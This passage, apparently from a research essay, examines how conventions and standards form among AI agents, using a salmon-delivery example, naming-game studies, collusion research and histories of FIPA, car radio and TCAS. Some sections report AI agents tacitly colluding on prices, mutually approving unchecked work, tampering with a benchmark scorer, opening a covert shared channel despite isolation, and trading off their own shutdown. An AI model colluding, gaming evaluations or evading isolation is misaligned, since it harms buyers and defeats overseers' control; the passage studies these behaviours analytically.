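The threshold also depends on which convention would replace the current one. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured it for every pair among eight words for emotions. In one group based on a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could move the rest from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%. Attackers can sometimes avoid a high threshold by first moving the group to a third word that is easier to reach, and then to their target. Fewer than 10% of these two-step routes needed fewer committed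 agents in total than the direct route, but defenders would have to check them all. Sometimes just making a third word available lowered the threshold.

The position of the committed agents matters even more. In the network where some agents had far more neighbours than others, Passaro and colleagues found a median threshold of 16% when they placed committed agents at random. It fell to 3% when the committed agents were the best-connected and rose to 35% when they were the worst-connected. In the salmon trade, a wholesaler's agent that deals with every restaurant and hotel in the city would be one of the best-connected. An attacker who controls such agents only needs them to keep making the same choice, and doesn't have to hack anyone or send malicious instructions.

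A committed minority can also form without an attacker. If one developer supplies a quarter of all purchasing agents and has hard-coded their delivery day, other developers' agents may adopt the same day, even though nobody proposed it as a standard.

### The case for letting conventions form

The best argument for emergence is that a convention can use information that no designer has. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument about customs and markets. The restaurant's cold store may be full on Mondays, the hotel may need fish for weekend banquets, and the wholesaler's van may already pass both on Wednesdays. Agents that try several days and keep the one that works can settle on Wednesday without anyone collecting these facts. They can also change the day when the hotel stops holding banquets, whereas a rule that sets Monday as the delivery day would need an amendment.

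The naming game can't test this argument because all its options are equally good. Sriraman and colleagues trained agents specifically to try out conventions, and those agents did find better conventions when there were any. But agents that only respond to past play can get stuck with a worse convention, as the pooling example showed.

Emergent conventions need no central authority. In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, agents agreed on conventions without knowing that a group existed, whereas a standards body would first have to bring the companies together. Conventions are also easier to reform when a small minority can change them. Five committed agents in a group of 24 could overturn Claude's convention in either direction, so they could replace a bad convention as well as a good one. Flint and colleagues suggest in *Indirect tipping* that defenders could use intermediate conventions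 to steer a group out of a harmful one. However, somebody has to decide which conventions are harmful and run the committed agents, so the group would no longer be developing its conventions by itself.

### Conventions at other people's expense

A convention can be good for the agents that follow it and bad for everyone else. Suppose two wholesalers each let an agent set the price of salmon. Each agent learns that cutting its price makes the other cut too, so both keep prices high. This is a convention, since each agent keeps its price high only because it expects the other to do the same. Economists call it collusion. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, which sellers arrange through means such as private messages, from tacit collusion, in which they use only public market information.

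*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts work from before LLM agents in which simple learning programs colluded tacitly, reaching prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found the same with LLM agents that nobody had told to collude. According to the summary of that study in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), small differences in the prompt changed prices substantially, and the agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning, its prices went up.

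Collusion is harder with more sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), LLM agents that put a high value on future profits raised prices by 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The collusion ended altogether when LLM agents competed with Q-learning agents, a simpler kind of learning program, because the Q-learning agents couldn't interpret the LLM agents' price signals.

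In that case, incompatible conventions protected the buyers. A cooperation standard that helps agents from different developers understand each other could remove this protection, so whoever writes it would need to consider price-fixing from the start. But incompatibility isn't a reliable protection, because different LLMs may understand each other well enough to collude anyway. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had to check each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, and rewarded them more for approving the work. The pairs learned to approve work without checking it. When Cahyono replaced one agent in a pair with a fresh one and kept the reward, the collusion formed again, even if the new agent was a different model.

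In these experiments, colluding pairs of agents also kept approving unchecked work after learning that the reward for it had stopped, and a penalty had no significant effect. Wiping the agents' memories ended the collusion every time, but a partial wipe often didn't. Fixing the fault that had made honest checking impossible also ended it immediately. So a convention formed through use can adapt when its circumstances change, but it doesn't always adapt when someone removes the incentive that started it.

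Harmful cooperation has happened outside such experiments too. Passaro and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together to tamper with the program that scored them on a benchmark, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Flint and colleagues, perhaps describing the same case, write that agents meant to run in isolation found a shared channel and developed conventions for using it within hours. Agents can coordinate even when no one instructs them to, or when someone tries to keep them apart.

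### From equal interests to unequal shares

The naming game is a game of pure coordination, because no agent is worse off if the group settles on M instead of Q. The results probably carry over to practical matters of that kind, such as which date format to use or which agent speaks first.

When the companies prefer different days, the convention also determines how they split the gains. A bias that is harmless when agents choose between two letters then benefits one side at the other's expense. If purchasing agents lean towards Monday because it comes first in the week, hotels lose 1 on every order compared with a Thursday convention. Nobody would have chosen this outcome or noticed it when testing a single agent.

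The committed agents in the experiments had nothing to gain from winning, but a developer that sells agents to hotels does. Its customers are better off if Thursday prevails, so it has a reason to build agents that insist on Thursday. The restaurants' agents also have a reason to resist. A restaurant's agent that knows how many hotels insist on Thursday should give way once more than 60% do, because the expected payoffs of the two days are equal at 60% (2 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.4). If it had no preference between the days, it should give way at 50%. Unequal stakes therefore make an established convention harder to shift, even when the other side's complaint is fair. Flint and colleagues say they tested only options with equal payoffs, and Ashery and colleagues leave unequal ones to future work.

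Young's model doesn't require equal interests, so in theory a population would still settle on a single day. But the model assumes that players adjust to what their partners have been doing, which LLM agents don't always do. In Bach or Stravinsky, GPT-4 picks its own favourite every round, as a committed minority would. Two agents that did this with different favourites would never match.

Bin Tareaf's tests suggest that agreeing on a name and bargaining over shares are separate skills. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing, but Bin Tareaf gave the refusing player 40 points, so a sensible player would refuse any lower offer. Qwen3-8B, which had formed a naming convention in every run, accepted offers of 10. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold correctly. It was also the only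 one trained to reason at length, so newer models may do better.

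## When is it worth waiting before fixing a standard?

Developers who write rules for AI agents today know little about how capable agents from different companies will deal with one another. If they wait until they know more, the agents may settle on a worse convention that nobody can easily change. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this general problem, later named the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify stepping in. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

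Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work. Collingridge put little faith in forecasting and recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. He defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if it turns out to be a mistake. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he advised picking options with low fixed costs and keeping several available. His examples of what to avoid included nuclear power and the space shuttle, which had long lead times and needed specialised infrastructure. By this test, a delivery-day rule that an agent reads from a settings file is safer than the same rule trained into the agent, because changing the trained rule requires retraining the agent.

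Control also gets harder because some people come to depend on the existing design and defend it. Once hotels are getting their Thursday deliveries, the developers who sell agents to hotels have a reason to keep the rule, even if people have since learned of problems with it.

### Agents whose dispositions still shift

Developers of AI agents still know little and can still make changes easily. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested how GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 treat other models. They told each model that it earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep, and would be shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose between packages that gave different amounts to itself and to another model. In some cases it could accept its own shutdown so that the other model would get 10,000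 extra credits.

Perrault and Wilder's prompts called the other model either a "continuation" or a "fork", and both versions explained that it duplicated the whole conversation so far. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown for a continuation but almost never for a fork.

The models' choices also depended on the setting. When the prompt added that future partners would see a record of its choices, GPT-5.6 Sol put more weight on the other model's credits, and GLM 5.3 also became more generous to models unlike itself. When the prompt described a repeated evaluation that scored models on their average credits, both became much less generous. Claude Fable 5.1 valued other models' credits as highly as its own in the basic version, and making its choices public changed little. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games, which Fable was more willing to see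 shut down. In the repeated evaluation, however, Fable favoured copies of itself.

Perrault and Wilder conclude that current models don't have very "sticky" dispositions, but warn that results from such an obviously simulated setting may not carry over to others. The choices also tested generosity more than bargaining. Still, a developer would probably struggle to write a good bargaining policy around behaviour that changes with one word of the prompt. Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't fully solve this, because some shifts in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour barely showed up in its reasoning summaries.

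Perrault and Wilder expect later models to have more persistent dispositions, since an agent that has to deal with strangers or work as a long-term employee is less useful if any prompt can reshape it. If they are right, waiting will give developers better evidence, because stable agents are easier to predict, but the agents will also be harder to change.

### The case for hurrying

Li, Liu and Yuen (2025), in *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization*, want developers to agree on a standard now, before today's patchwork of protocols becomes entrenched. They compare the situation to the "protocol wars" of the 1970s to 1990s, when incompatible designs held back computer networking until most of the world adopted TCP/IP, the protocols that still run the internet. Their proposal, LACP, has a few message types for stating a plan, carrying out an action and reporting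 the result, and requires every message to be signed. In one test, they changed the amount in a signed payment from 100 to 10,000, and the server rejected it.

LACP's proponents argue that it wouldn't stifle innovation because it would standardize only syntax, security and the reliable completion of transactions, leaving developers free to build whatever agents they like on top.

This is a good argument for fixing a message protocol early. Engineers have signed messages for decades, so a signature rule adopted now is unlikely to look like a mistake in a year. Nobody has comparable experience with bargaining policies, and LACP doesn't contain one. The history also supports early agreement less than the comparison suggests, because TCP/IP beat OSI, a rival set of protocols designed by international committees.

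### A small model of the choice

The model below uses invented numbers to show how these considerations trade off. Suppose a rule has two candidate designs, and agents will deal with each other for ten periods. The better design is worth 10 per period, the worse one is worth 8, and having no standard is worth 4. The developers' best guess today is right with probability 0.6. One period of use reveals which design is better, and changing from one standard to the other reduces the total value by S.

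If the developers fix their best guess now and it is right, they get 10 in each of the ten periods, or 100. If it is wrong, they get 8 in the first period, lose S when they switch, and get 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 98 − S. The average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (98 − S) = 99.2 − 0.4S.

If they wait one period and then fix the better design, they get 4 + 9 × 10 = 94. The two courses are equal when S is 13, so the developers should fix the standard now if switching would cost less than 13 and wait if it would cost more. (Above 18, switching isn't worth it, and they would keep the worse design. Fixing now is then worth 92 on average, still less than 94.)

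Fixing now wins even if a switch costs more than the better design produces in a whole period. This is because a mistake is neither certain nor, apart from the cost of switching, very harmful: the worse design is still twice as good as nothing. Changing the assumptions moves the threshold:

| Assumption | Value of waiting | When to fix now |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 94 | S below 13 |
| Today's guess is right 50% of the time | 94 | S below 10 |
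| Today's guess is right 80% of the time | 94 | Always |
| No standard is worth 6 a period | 96 | S below 8 |
| It takes two periods to learn which design is better | 88 | Always |

Once the developers' guess about the best standard is right more than 70% of the time, they should fix the standard now, even if they could never change it. Their guesses about signatures and message formats may well be that reliable. Their guess about bargaining policies may be little better than a coin toss, so there they should care much more about how hard it would be to switch, and experience with internet protocols suggests that it can be very hard.

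### When waiting ends badly

So far the model assumes that everyone adopts the better design after a period of waiting, but agents left to themselves can settle on a poor convention. Suppose the agents form a convention during the first period, it is the better design 80% of the time, and they keep it from then on. Waiting then yields 4 + 9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8) = 90.4.

A standard fixed today that nobody can ever change yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. Fixing it now is better than waiting for a convention because the agents never go without a standard, although the developers' guess is less reliable than the convention and equally permanent. The convention would have to be the better design about 89% of the time to make up for the agents' losses while they wait. The same is true of a rule that developers write after a period of study and can't change later, if their evidence comes from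 models that behave differently from the next generation. Whether to wait therefore depends on how much is lost in switching, how good the later standard is, and how much the agents lose in the interval.

A poor convention can stick even when most agents would prefer another. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes a model by the economist Brian Arthur in which users arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Most prefer B, but the first user happens to prefer A. The second prefers B but would rather share A with one other person than use B alone, so they also choose A. Every later user faces a larger A network and makes the same choice. If the second had chosen B, the other users who preferred B would have followed.

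Better information would help developers avoid an inferior standard. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that firms with identical preferences and complete information don't get trapped in an inferior standard, but firms with incomplete information can. Developers of AI agents are in a worse position than most firms, because they may not know even their own agents' bargaining policies.

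Farrell and Klemperer also point out that a market can settle too soon. Locking in the best design known today gives up the chance to adopt a better one later, and early users have little reason to take that loss into account. In 1888, there was some chance that a better keyboard than QWERTY would turn up, but a typist who waited for it would have borne the burden of waiting while later typists got the benefit. In the first version of the model, everyone kept the choice open until they knew more. Agents left to form their own conventions may settle before then, so somebody has to keep the choice open for them. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, cite a suggestion by Cabral and Kretschmer that governments should sometimes prolong a contest between standards to gather more information, if settling on the worse one would cause a large loss.

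Europe and the United States made opposite choices on mobile phones. Cabral and Kretschmer describe the European Commission as mainly concerned with early standardization, and Europe adopted a single second-generation standard, GSM. The United States let operators choose, and some picked CDMA, a later design that could usually carry more calls in the same amount of radio spectrum. Li and colleagues recount in their history of telecoms that Europe's third-generation standard, UMTS, adopted a wideband form of CDMA. In effect, Europe fixed a standard early and switched once a better design had proved itself. The timing helped, though, because carrying much more data required a new radio system anyway.

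### Committees and markets

Waiting also takes longer if the developers can't agree once they know more. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways for a pair of firms to reach a common standard when both want compatibility but prefer different designs. In a committee, the firms negotiate before either makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, each can commit to its own design without negotiating and hope the other follows. If both commit at the same time, their products stay incompatible.

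The delivery game illustrates the difference. As before, a company gains 3 from a joint order on its preferred day and 2 from one on the other day. Suppose each round of delay reduces these gains by 10%. In the market version, each agent decides in every round whether to commit to its company's preferred day or wait. If both play the same equilibrium strategy, each has about a 42% chance of committing in each round. The game ends after about one and a half rounds on average, but in 26% of cases the agents commit to different days and never get a discount. Each company gains 1.75 on average.

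In the committee version, each agent decides in every round whether to insist or give way. If both give way, a coin toss picks the day. Each agent has about a 19% chance of giving way in each round, and agreement takes about three rounds. But they always agree eventually, and each company gains 2.09 on average.

Farrell and Saloner found the same pattern in their model. The committee was slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it did better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. It did better still when firms could also act unilaterally during the talks.

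The committee in the delivery example still wastes a lot. Each company would have gained 2 by giving way at once, so it gained only 0.09 more by haggling. If the companies had tossed a coin at the start, each would have averaged 2.5. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) studied cases where one proposal is better than the other and only its sponsor knows how good it is. Delay then has some use, because sponsors of good proposals hold out longer. Either haggling or an immediate random choice can be better, depending on the circumstances. Letting a neutral party break deadlocks can improve on both, even if that party knows nothing about the quality of the proposals.

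Committees get slower as more members join and as the stakes grow. In a committee of two, either member can end the dispute by conceding. But Farrell and Klemperer explain that when a standard needs nearly everyone's consent, a member gains nothing by conceding until the others concede too, so the talks can last a very long time. Farrell and Simcoe report in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, increased as the internet became a commercial platform.

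This is an argument for starting early, before companies have committed to rival designs. Farrell (1996), in *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization*, discusses starting early as one way to reduce delay. In the model above, if a period of haggling followed the period of learning, the value of waiting would fall from 94 to 88, below the 92 from a permanent guess. But committees that start early may have less technology to work with. Farrell and Simcoe note that companies have little incentive to contribute technology before they see a commercial opportunity, so early standards rely heavily on universities and government laboratories.

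### Evidence that appears only after adoption

A more basic objection to waiting is that it may teach developers nothing. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the first half of Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and scale it up. The model assumed that a period without a standard would reveal which design was better. If only using a standard can reveal that, developers who wait a period still have the same 60% guess and one period fewer to benefit from a standard. Waiting then leaves them between 5 and 6 points worse off than fixing the standard now, however large S is.

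Developers could instead run a pilot. Suppose a tenth of the agents use the developers' best guess in the first period, the rest have no standard, and everyone then adopts whichever design the pilot shows to be better. The first period is worth 0.1 × 9.2 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.52 on average, and the other nine are worth 90 in total. If the guess was wrong, only the agents in the pilot have to switch, which subtracts 0.1S. The expected total is 94.52 − 0.04S, which is higher than the total from fixing the standard for everyone when S is above 13. A pilot therefore gives developers most of the benefit of waiting, even when waiting alone would teach them nothing, and it fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse.

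A pilot may not show what would happen at full scale. In the naming games of Flint and colleagues, the convention a group adopted could depend on its size, so a trial with a few dozen agents might favour a different design from a market with thousands. Companies may also behave better in a trial of a few deliveries than in a market where the outcome decides who gets the better deal for years.

The agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less generous when the prompt described a repeated evaluation scored on credits. GLM 5.3 mentioned in 19% of its responses that the situation might be a test or simulation, even when it hadn't been told so. Perrault and Wilder regard such rates as a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

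## What happened when machines' coordination rules were fixed in advance?

Engineers have written rules several times for how machines should deal with one another before many of those machines existed. American researchers did this for software agents in the early 1990s, but few agents ever followed the rules. The US government reserved radio channels for cars in 1999, and hardly any cars used them. Aviation authorities required airliners to carry a device that keeps them from colliding. Airliners all over the world carry it, but correcting a known flaw in it took about fifteen years.

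### Languages for software agents

In 1990, researchers backed by DARPA, the US military's research agency, began designing the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), a common language for programs written by different teams. In *An Overview of KQML* (1992), Finin, McKay and Fritzson expected agents to use it to design products together or plan transport.

*Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) sets out a draft list of message types. An agent that sends *tell*, for example, states that a sentence is among its beliefs, and one that sends *achieve* asks the receiver to make something true. The design drew mainly on two prototypes. One linked planning and scheduling programs, and the other linked design programs working together on an electromechanical device. The programs in each prototype had a common task, so neither showed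 how the language would work between agents with different aims. Finin and colleagues foresaw such agents, so their definitions constrain only the sender and leave the receiver free in how it responds. Developers could also support just a few of the message types and add their own, and KQML split into dialects.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities founded in 1996, tried to be stricter. FIPA (2002) published the final version of a library of 22 message types, each with a definition in formal logic. Under the definition of *inform*, agent i may inform agent j that a statement φ is true only if

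Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Here, Bᵢφ means that the sender, i, believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that the receiver, j, believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way without being sure. So the sender must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender must also intend the receiver to believe φ, but the receiver decides whether to trust the message.

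Suppose the hotel's agent informs the restaurant's agent that the hotel's cold store is full on Mondays. The hotel's agent has followed the standard if it believes this and broken it if it is bluffing to get Thursday deliveries, but the restaurant's agent receives the same message either way. The definition also rules out some harmless messages. Once the agents have settled on Thursday, neither can end the conversation by informing the other that the day is Thursday, because each believes the other already knows.

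FIPA defined its bargaining messages in terms of *inform*. An agent that agrees to a request informs the other agent that it intends to carry it out, so a promise is a report of an intention, and the other agent can't observe intentions or beliefs. FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but declared such cases out of scope. This excluded much ordinary bargaining, since buyers rarely reveal the highest price they would pay.

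### Rules that nobody can check

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked how anyone could tell whether a program obeys such a definition. Checking a message's format is trivial, but checking its meaning requires knowing what the program believes, and nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of the kind FIPA used to an arbitrary program. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) summarises a related objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, that no third party can verify an agent's private mental states and that a rule cannot serve as a standard if nobody can test compliance with it.

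Wooldridge's remedy was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that depends only on the states a program can be in. A program knows something if it is true in every situation that would leave the program in its present state. If the hotel agent's memory can read "full" only when the cold store is full, then the agent knows the store is full whenever its memory reads "full". Checking whether an agent complies then becomes ordinary program verification. However, the tester needs the program and has to be able to reason about it, as the players do in program games, and reasoning about a language model in this way is very hard.

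Singh preferred to ground meaning in public commitments, as *G2CP* (2026) recounts. On this view, an agent that accepts Thursday has made a commitment, whatever it believed at the time, and anyone who saw the message can later check whether the agent kept it.

The untestable definitions may not be what held FIPA back, because developers mostly ignored them. *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) reports that most developers read messages informally, taking a message's meaning from its place in an agreed sequence. The formats worked fairly well. In tests in 1999 and 2001, agents built with three different toolkits could work together after minor changes. Poslad's survey in 2003 found 80 projects that reported using FIPA's standards, and a European trial network connected nearly 150 separate systems. Developers in an earlier trial had more trouble with the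 theory, and often couldn't tell an agent's intentions from its desires when they wrote the code.

The FIPA standard never spread to the open web. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the standard's complexity, since the web favoured simple requests that don't depend on earlier ones, while FIPA's agents held long, structured conversations. Even agents that complied with the standard needed extra agreements before they could work together. Petrova and colleagues think the main bottleneck was that agents weren't capable enough to create applications that would make a complicated standard worth adopting.

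Agents with that capability arrived about twenty years later, and their developers took little from FIPA. According to *G2CP*, agents based on language models typically write to one another in natural language instead of using structured protocols. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that this brings back the ambiguity that formal languages were meant to remove. Agents in some recent systems do exchange explicit commitments, as *The Civilization Framework* notes, but those systems follow Singh's idea rather than FIPA's definitions.

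### Radio between cars

In 1999, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved 75 megahertz of radio spectrum for transport and designated Dedicated Short-Range Communications (DSRC) as the technology for road safety. A car with DSRC broadcasts its position and speed several times a second, so that nearby cars can warn their drivers if, for example, it brakes out of sight behind a truck.

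The radio rules were in place by 2004, and engineers finished the underlying wireless standard in 2010. The first American car with a factory-fitted radio of this kind, a Cadillac, went on sale in 2017. That January, the road safety regulator proposed requiring DSRC-type radios in all new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023.

All drivers want to avoid crashes, and testers can easily check whether a radio sends the right message. But a radio warns a driver only about cars that also have one. If a tenth of cars have radios and cars meet at random, both cars have one in only 1% of encounters. Even if half have them, three-quarters of encounters are unprotected. The first buyers therefore get almost no benefit for their money, and manufacturers have little reason to go first.

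Meanwhile, the mobile phone industry developed an alternative called cellular vehicle-to-everything, or C-V2X, which can't communicate with DSRC. According to the FCC's *Modernizing the 5.9 GHz Band* (2020), manufacturers had barely deployed DSRC, and the spectrum had gone largely unused. In November 2020, the FCC opened 45 of the 75 megahertz to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi and kept 30 for vehicles, which would have to use C-V2X. ITS America, a transport technology association, challenged the decision in court, but a federal appeals court denied the challenge in 2022, according to a later FCC order.

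The old standard still hindered its replacement, because the FCC's rules required DSRC and anyone who wanted to use C-V2X needed a waiver. When the FCC granted one, it reasoned that insisting on the existing rules would "further entrench" the technology it had decided to replace (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Approves C-V2X Technology for Connected Vehicles Ahead of Final ITS Rules*, 2023). The final rules came in November 2024, four years after the decision, and ITS America welcomed them in *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024). The FCC (2025) set 14 December 2026 as the end of DSRC operations.

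A poor early choice kept valuable spectrum mostly idle for two decades, but it was fairly easy to undo because few cars depended on it. In Collingridge's terms, the standard stayed easy to control only because it had failed. C-V2X replaces the old technology, but the first cars to carry it will also have few others to communicate with.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration decided in 1981 to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. The device queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and estimates how soon each aircraft will pass. If a collision looks possible within roughly 15 to 35 seconds, TCAS gives the pilots a spoken instruction to climb or descend.

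Two aircraft are no safer if both climb, so their devices have to choose opposite directions. Whichever device decides first sends the other a message ruling out the direction it chose, so if it has chosen to climb, the other can only descend. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment. Every transponder has a unique numerical address, and the aircraft with the higher address then reverses its choice.

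Airlines flew prototypes of TCAS, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, in the early 1980s, before any airline had to install it. After two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made TCAS compulsory, and airliners with more than 30 seats had to carry it by the end of 1993. Europe began requiring it in 2000. Engineers revised the software several times during these years, partly to reduce needless alarms.

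On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

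The devices had selected opposite directions, as designed. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, found in their 2004 report that the controller had intervened too late and that the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed the way authorities had introduced TCAS, because the international rules, the manufacturer's guidance and the airlines' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about what a crew should do. The rule covered only the two devices, and the controller didn't know which instructions they had given the pilots.

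TCAS could in principle have detected that the Tupolev wasn't climbing and told the Boeing to climb instead. The version in use, 7.0, could reverse an instruction in some encounters, but generally not when the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, as they do when both descend together. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, had identified the weakness in 2000, and engineers had proposed a correction before the collision. A later analysis found that the correction would have prevented the accident if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversed instruction and the Tupolev had kept descending.

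The corrected version, 7.1, became a published standard in 2008. The European Commission made it compulsory in 2011, with deadlines of March 2012 for new aircraft and December 2015 for those already flying. The second deadline came about fifteen years after Eurocontrol found the flaw and thirteen after the collision. Engineers had to test the new logic against a huge range of encounters, and airlines had to refit aircraft in daily service. Aviation authorities changed the instructions to pilots much faster, clarifying in international procedures by the end of 2003 that a crew should follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise.

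### Why the aircraft rule succeeded

The table compares the three cases on the conditions that seem most likely to have mattered:

| | Agent languages | Car radio | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the parties want the same outcome? | Designers assumed sincerity | Yes | Yes |
| Could outsiders test compliance? | Format yes, meaning no | Yes | Yes |
| Was there a mandate? | No | Proposed, never adopted | Yes |
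| Did the first adopter benefit? | Rarely | Hardly | Yes |

The car radio also had shared interests and testable rules, so those weren't enough. TCAS had a legal mandate as well, and it was useful to the first airline that installed it because it can steer an aircraft away from any other with an altitude-reporting transponder, even one without TCAS. The coordination rule came into play more often as more aircraft carried TCAS.

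We can't tell from these cases whether the mandate or the early benefit mattered more, because TCAS had both and the others had neither. Real demand is also hard to separate from the mandate, since Congress acted after a crash frightened the public. FIPA at least suggests that a technically workable standard can still fail if it arrives before anyone needs it. Developers of today's agents are less likely to have that problem, as companies already use agents to buy, sell and write software.

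FIPA's experience also bears on how to word a cooperation standard. A developer can use a message log to check whether an agent accepted the earliest day either side proposed, but not whether the agent believed what it said about the cold store. If a standard has to cover honesty, it could require evidence, such as a signed temperature reading, or penalise statements that later prove false.

None of these rules had to settle conflicts of interest between the machines' operators. Neither crew cares whether it climbs or descends, so breaking a tie by transponder address gives no airline an advantage. If the delivery agents settled ties the same way, the company with the lower address would get its preferred day every week. Companies would then compete for low addresses or reject the rule.

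A crew that ignores TCAS also endangers itself, whereas a hotel's agent that ignores the delivery rule may get the Thursday deliveries it wants. A mandate could still work in such a market if violations were visible and the penalties exceeded the gains, but TCAS provides no evidence of how large the penalties would have to be. Organisations did have opposed interests in the dispute over car radio, but they fought in court and before the regulator over which standard to adopt, and the cars themselves had nothing to bargain over.

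Überlingen still shows what can happen when only one side obeys a rule. Suppose the restaurant's owner overrides its agent after the hotel's agent has committed to a joint order for Monday. The hotel then pays the ordinary price for fish on a day it didn't want, and would have done better if its agent had ignored the rule and ordered for Thursday.

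## Is agreement easier before anyone knows who will be stronger?

Airlines had no stake in how TCAS broke a tie, but developers of AI agents will care which bargaining rule applies to them. They may not yet know which rule would favour their own agents. Developers who don't know have little reason to fight over the choice, which suggests agreeing on a rule before anyone knows who will be stronger.

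### Two kinds of veil

One version of this idea is a thought experiment. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a moral judgement about society is the choice a person would make if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or the odds of being rich or poor. Both men were trying to justify principles, not predict what a real group would sign.

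Harsanyi's chooser wants the highest average, while Rawls's parties protect whoever ends up worst off. In a game from Stastny and colleagues, one agreement gives the players 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. Harsanyi's reasoning favours the first, which averages 2.5. Rawls's would favour the second, though he didn't intend it for single deals. Hiding people's positions removes their selfish reasons to disagree, but they can still disagree about how much risk to accept.

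The other version concerns real people who can't predict the distant future. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that citizens choosing a constitution don't know whether they will be in the majority or the minority on votes many years away, so even self-interested citizens might agree unanimously on fair voting rules. Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan later called this a "veil of uncertainty". Oran Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) explains that people behind Rawls's veil don't know their roles in society, whereas people behind the veil of uncertainty find it hard to predict how a rule will affect them over time.

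Oran Young, a political scientist (not the Young whose model of conventions is described earlier), used the second veil to explain why governments sometimes manage to agree on rules for shared problems such as pollution. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he argued that negotiators who know exactly which deals are possible immediately push for the one that suits them best, while those who don't know must explore the options together. They may miss the best deals, but they are less likely to reach deadlock.

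### Applying it to AI developers

In 2021, Torges applied this argument to AI developers. He expects today's developers to know less than their later systems about their own values, which bargaining rules they prefer and what each rule would lead to. This uncertainty makes rival rules look similar in value. Developers are much surer that conflict between their systems would be harmful, so they have a strong reason to agree on some rule and only weak reasons to prefer one over another.

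He adds that people tend to fear losses more than they value gains of the same size, and don't scale up their concern in proportion to the stakes. Both habits should make human negotiators care more about avoiding a disaster than about winning a larger share. He expects these habits to be weaker in AI systems.

The delivery game shows how much agreement depends on what developers know about their future positions. Suppose two developers choose a rule before either has customers in the salmon trade. Rule A schedules a joint order for the earlier of the two days their agents propose, and rule B schedules it for the later. One developer will serve restaurants, which prefer Mondays, and the other will serve hotels, which prefer Thursdays. As before, an order is worth 3 to the side that gets its preferred day and 2 to the other.

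Let p be the probability that the first developer gets the restaurants. Rule A is then worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p to that developer, and rule B is worth 3 − p, so A's value minus B's is 2p − 1. If both developers agree on p, these values are swapped for the second developer, with rule A worth 3 − p and rule B worth 2 + p.
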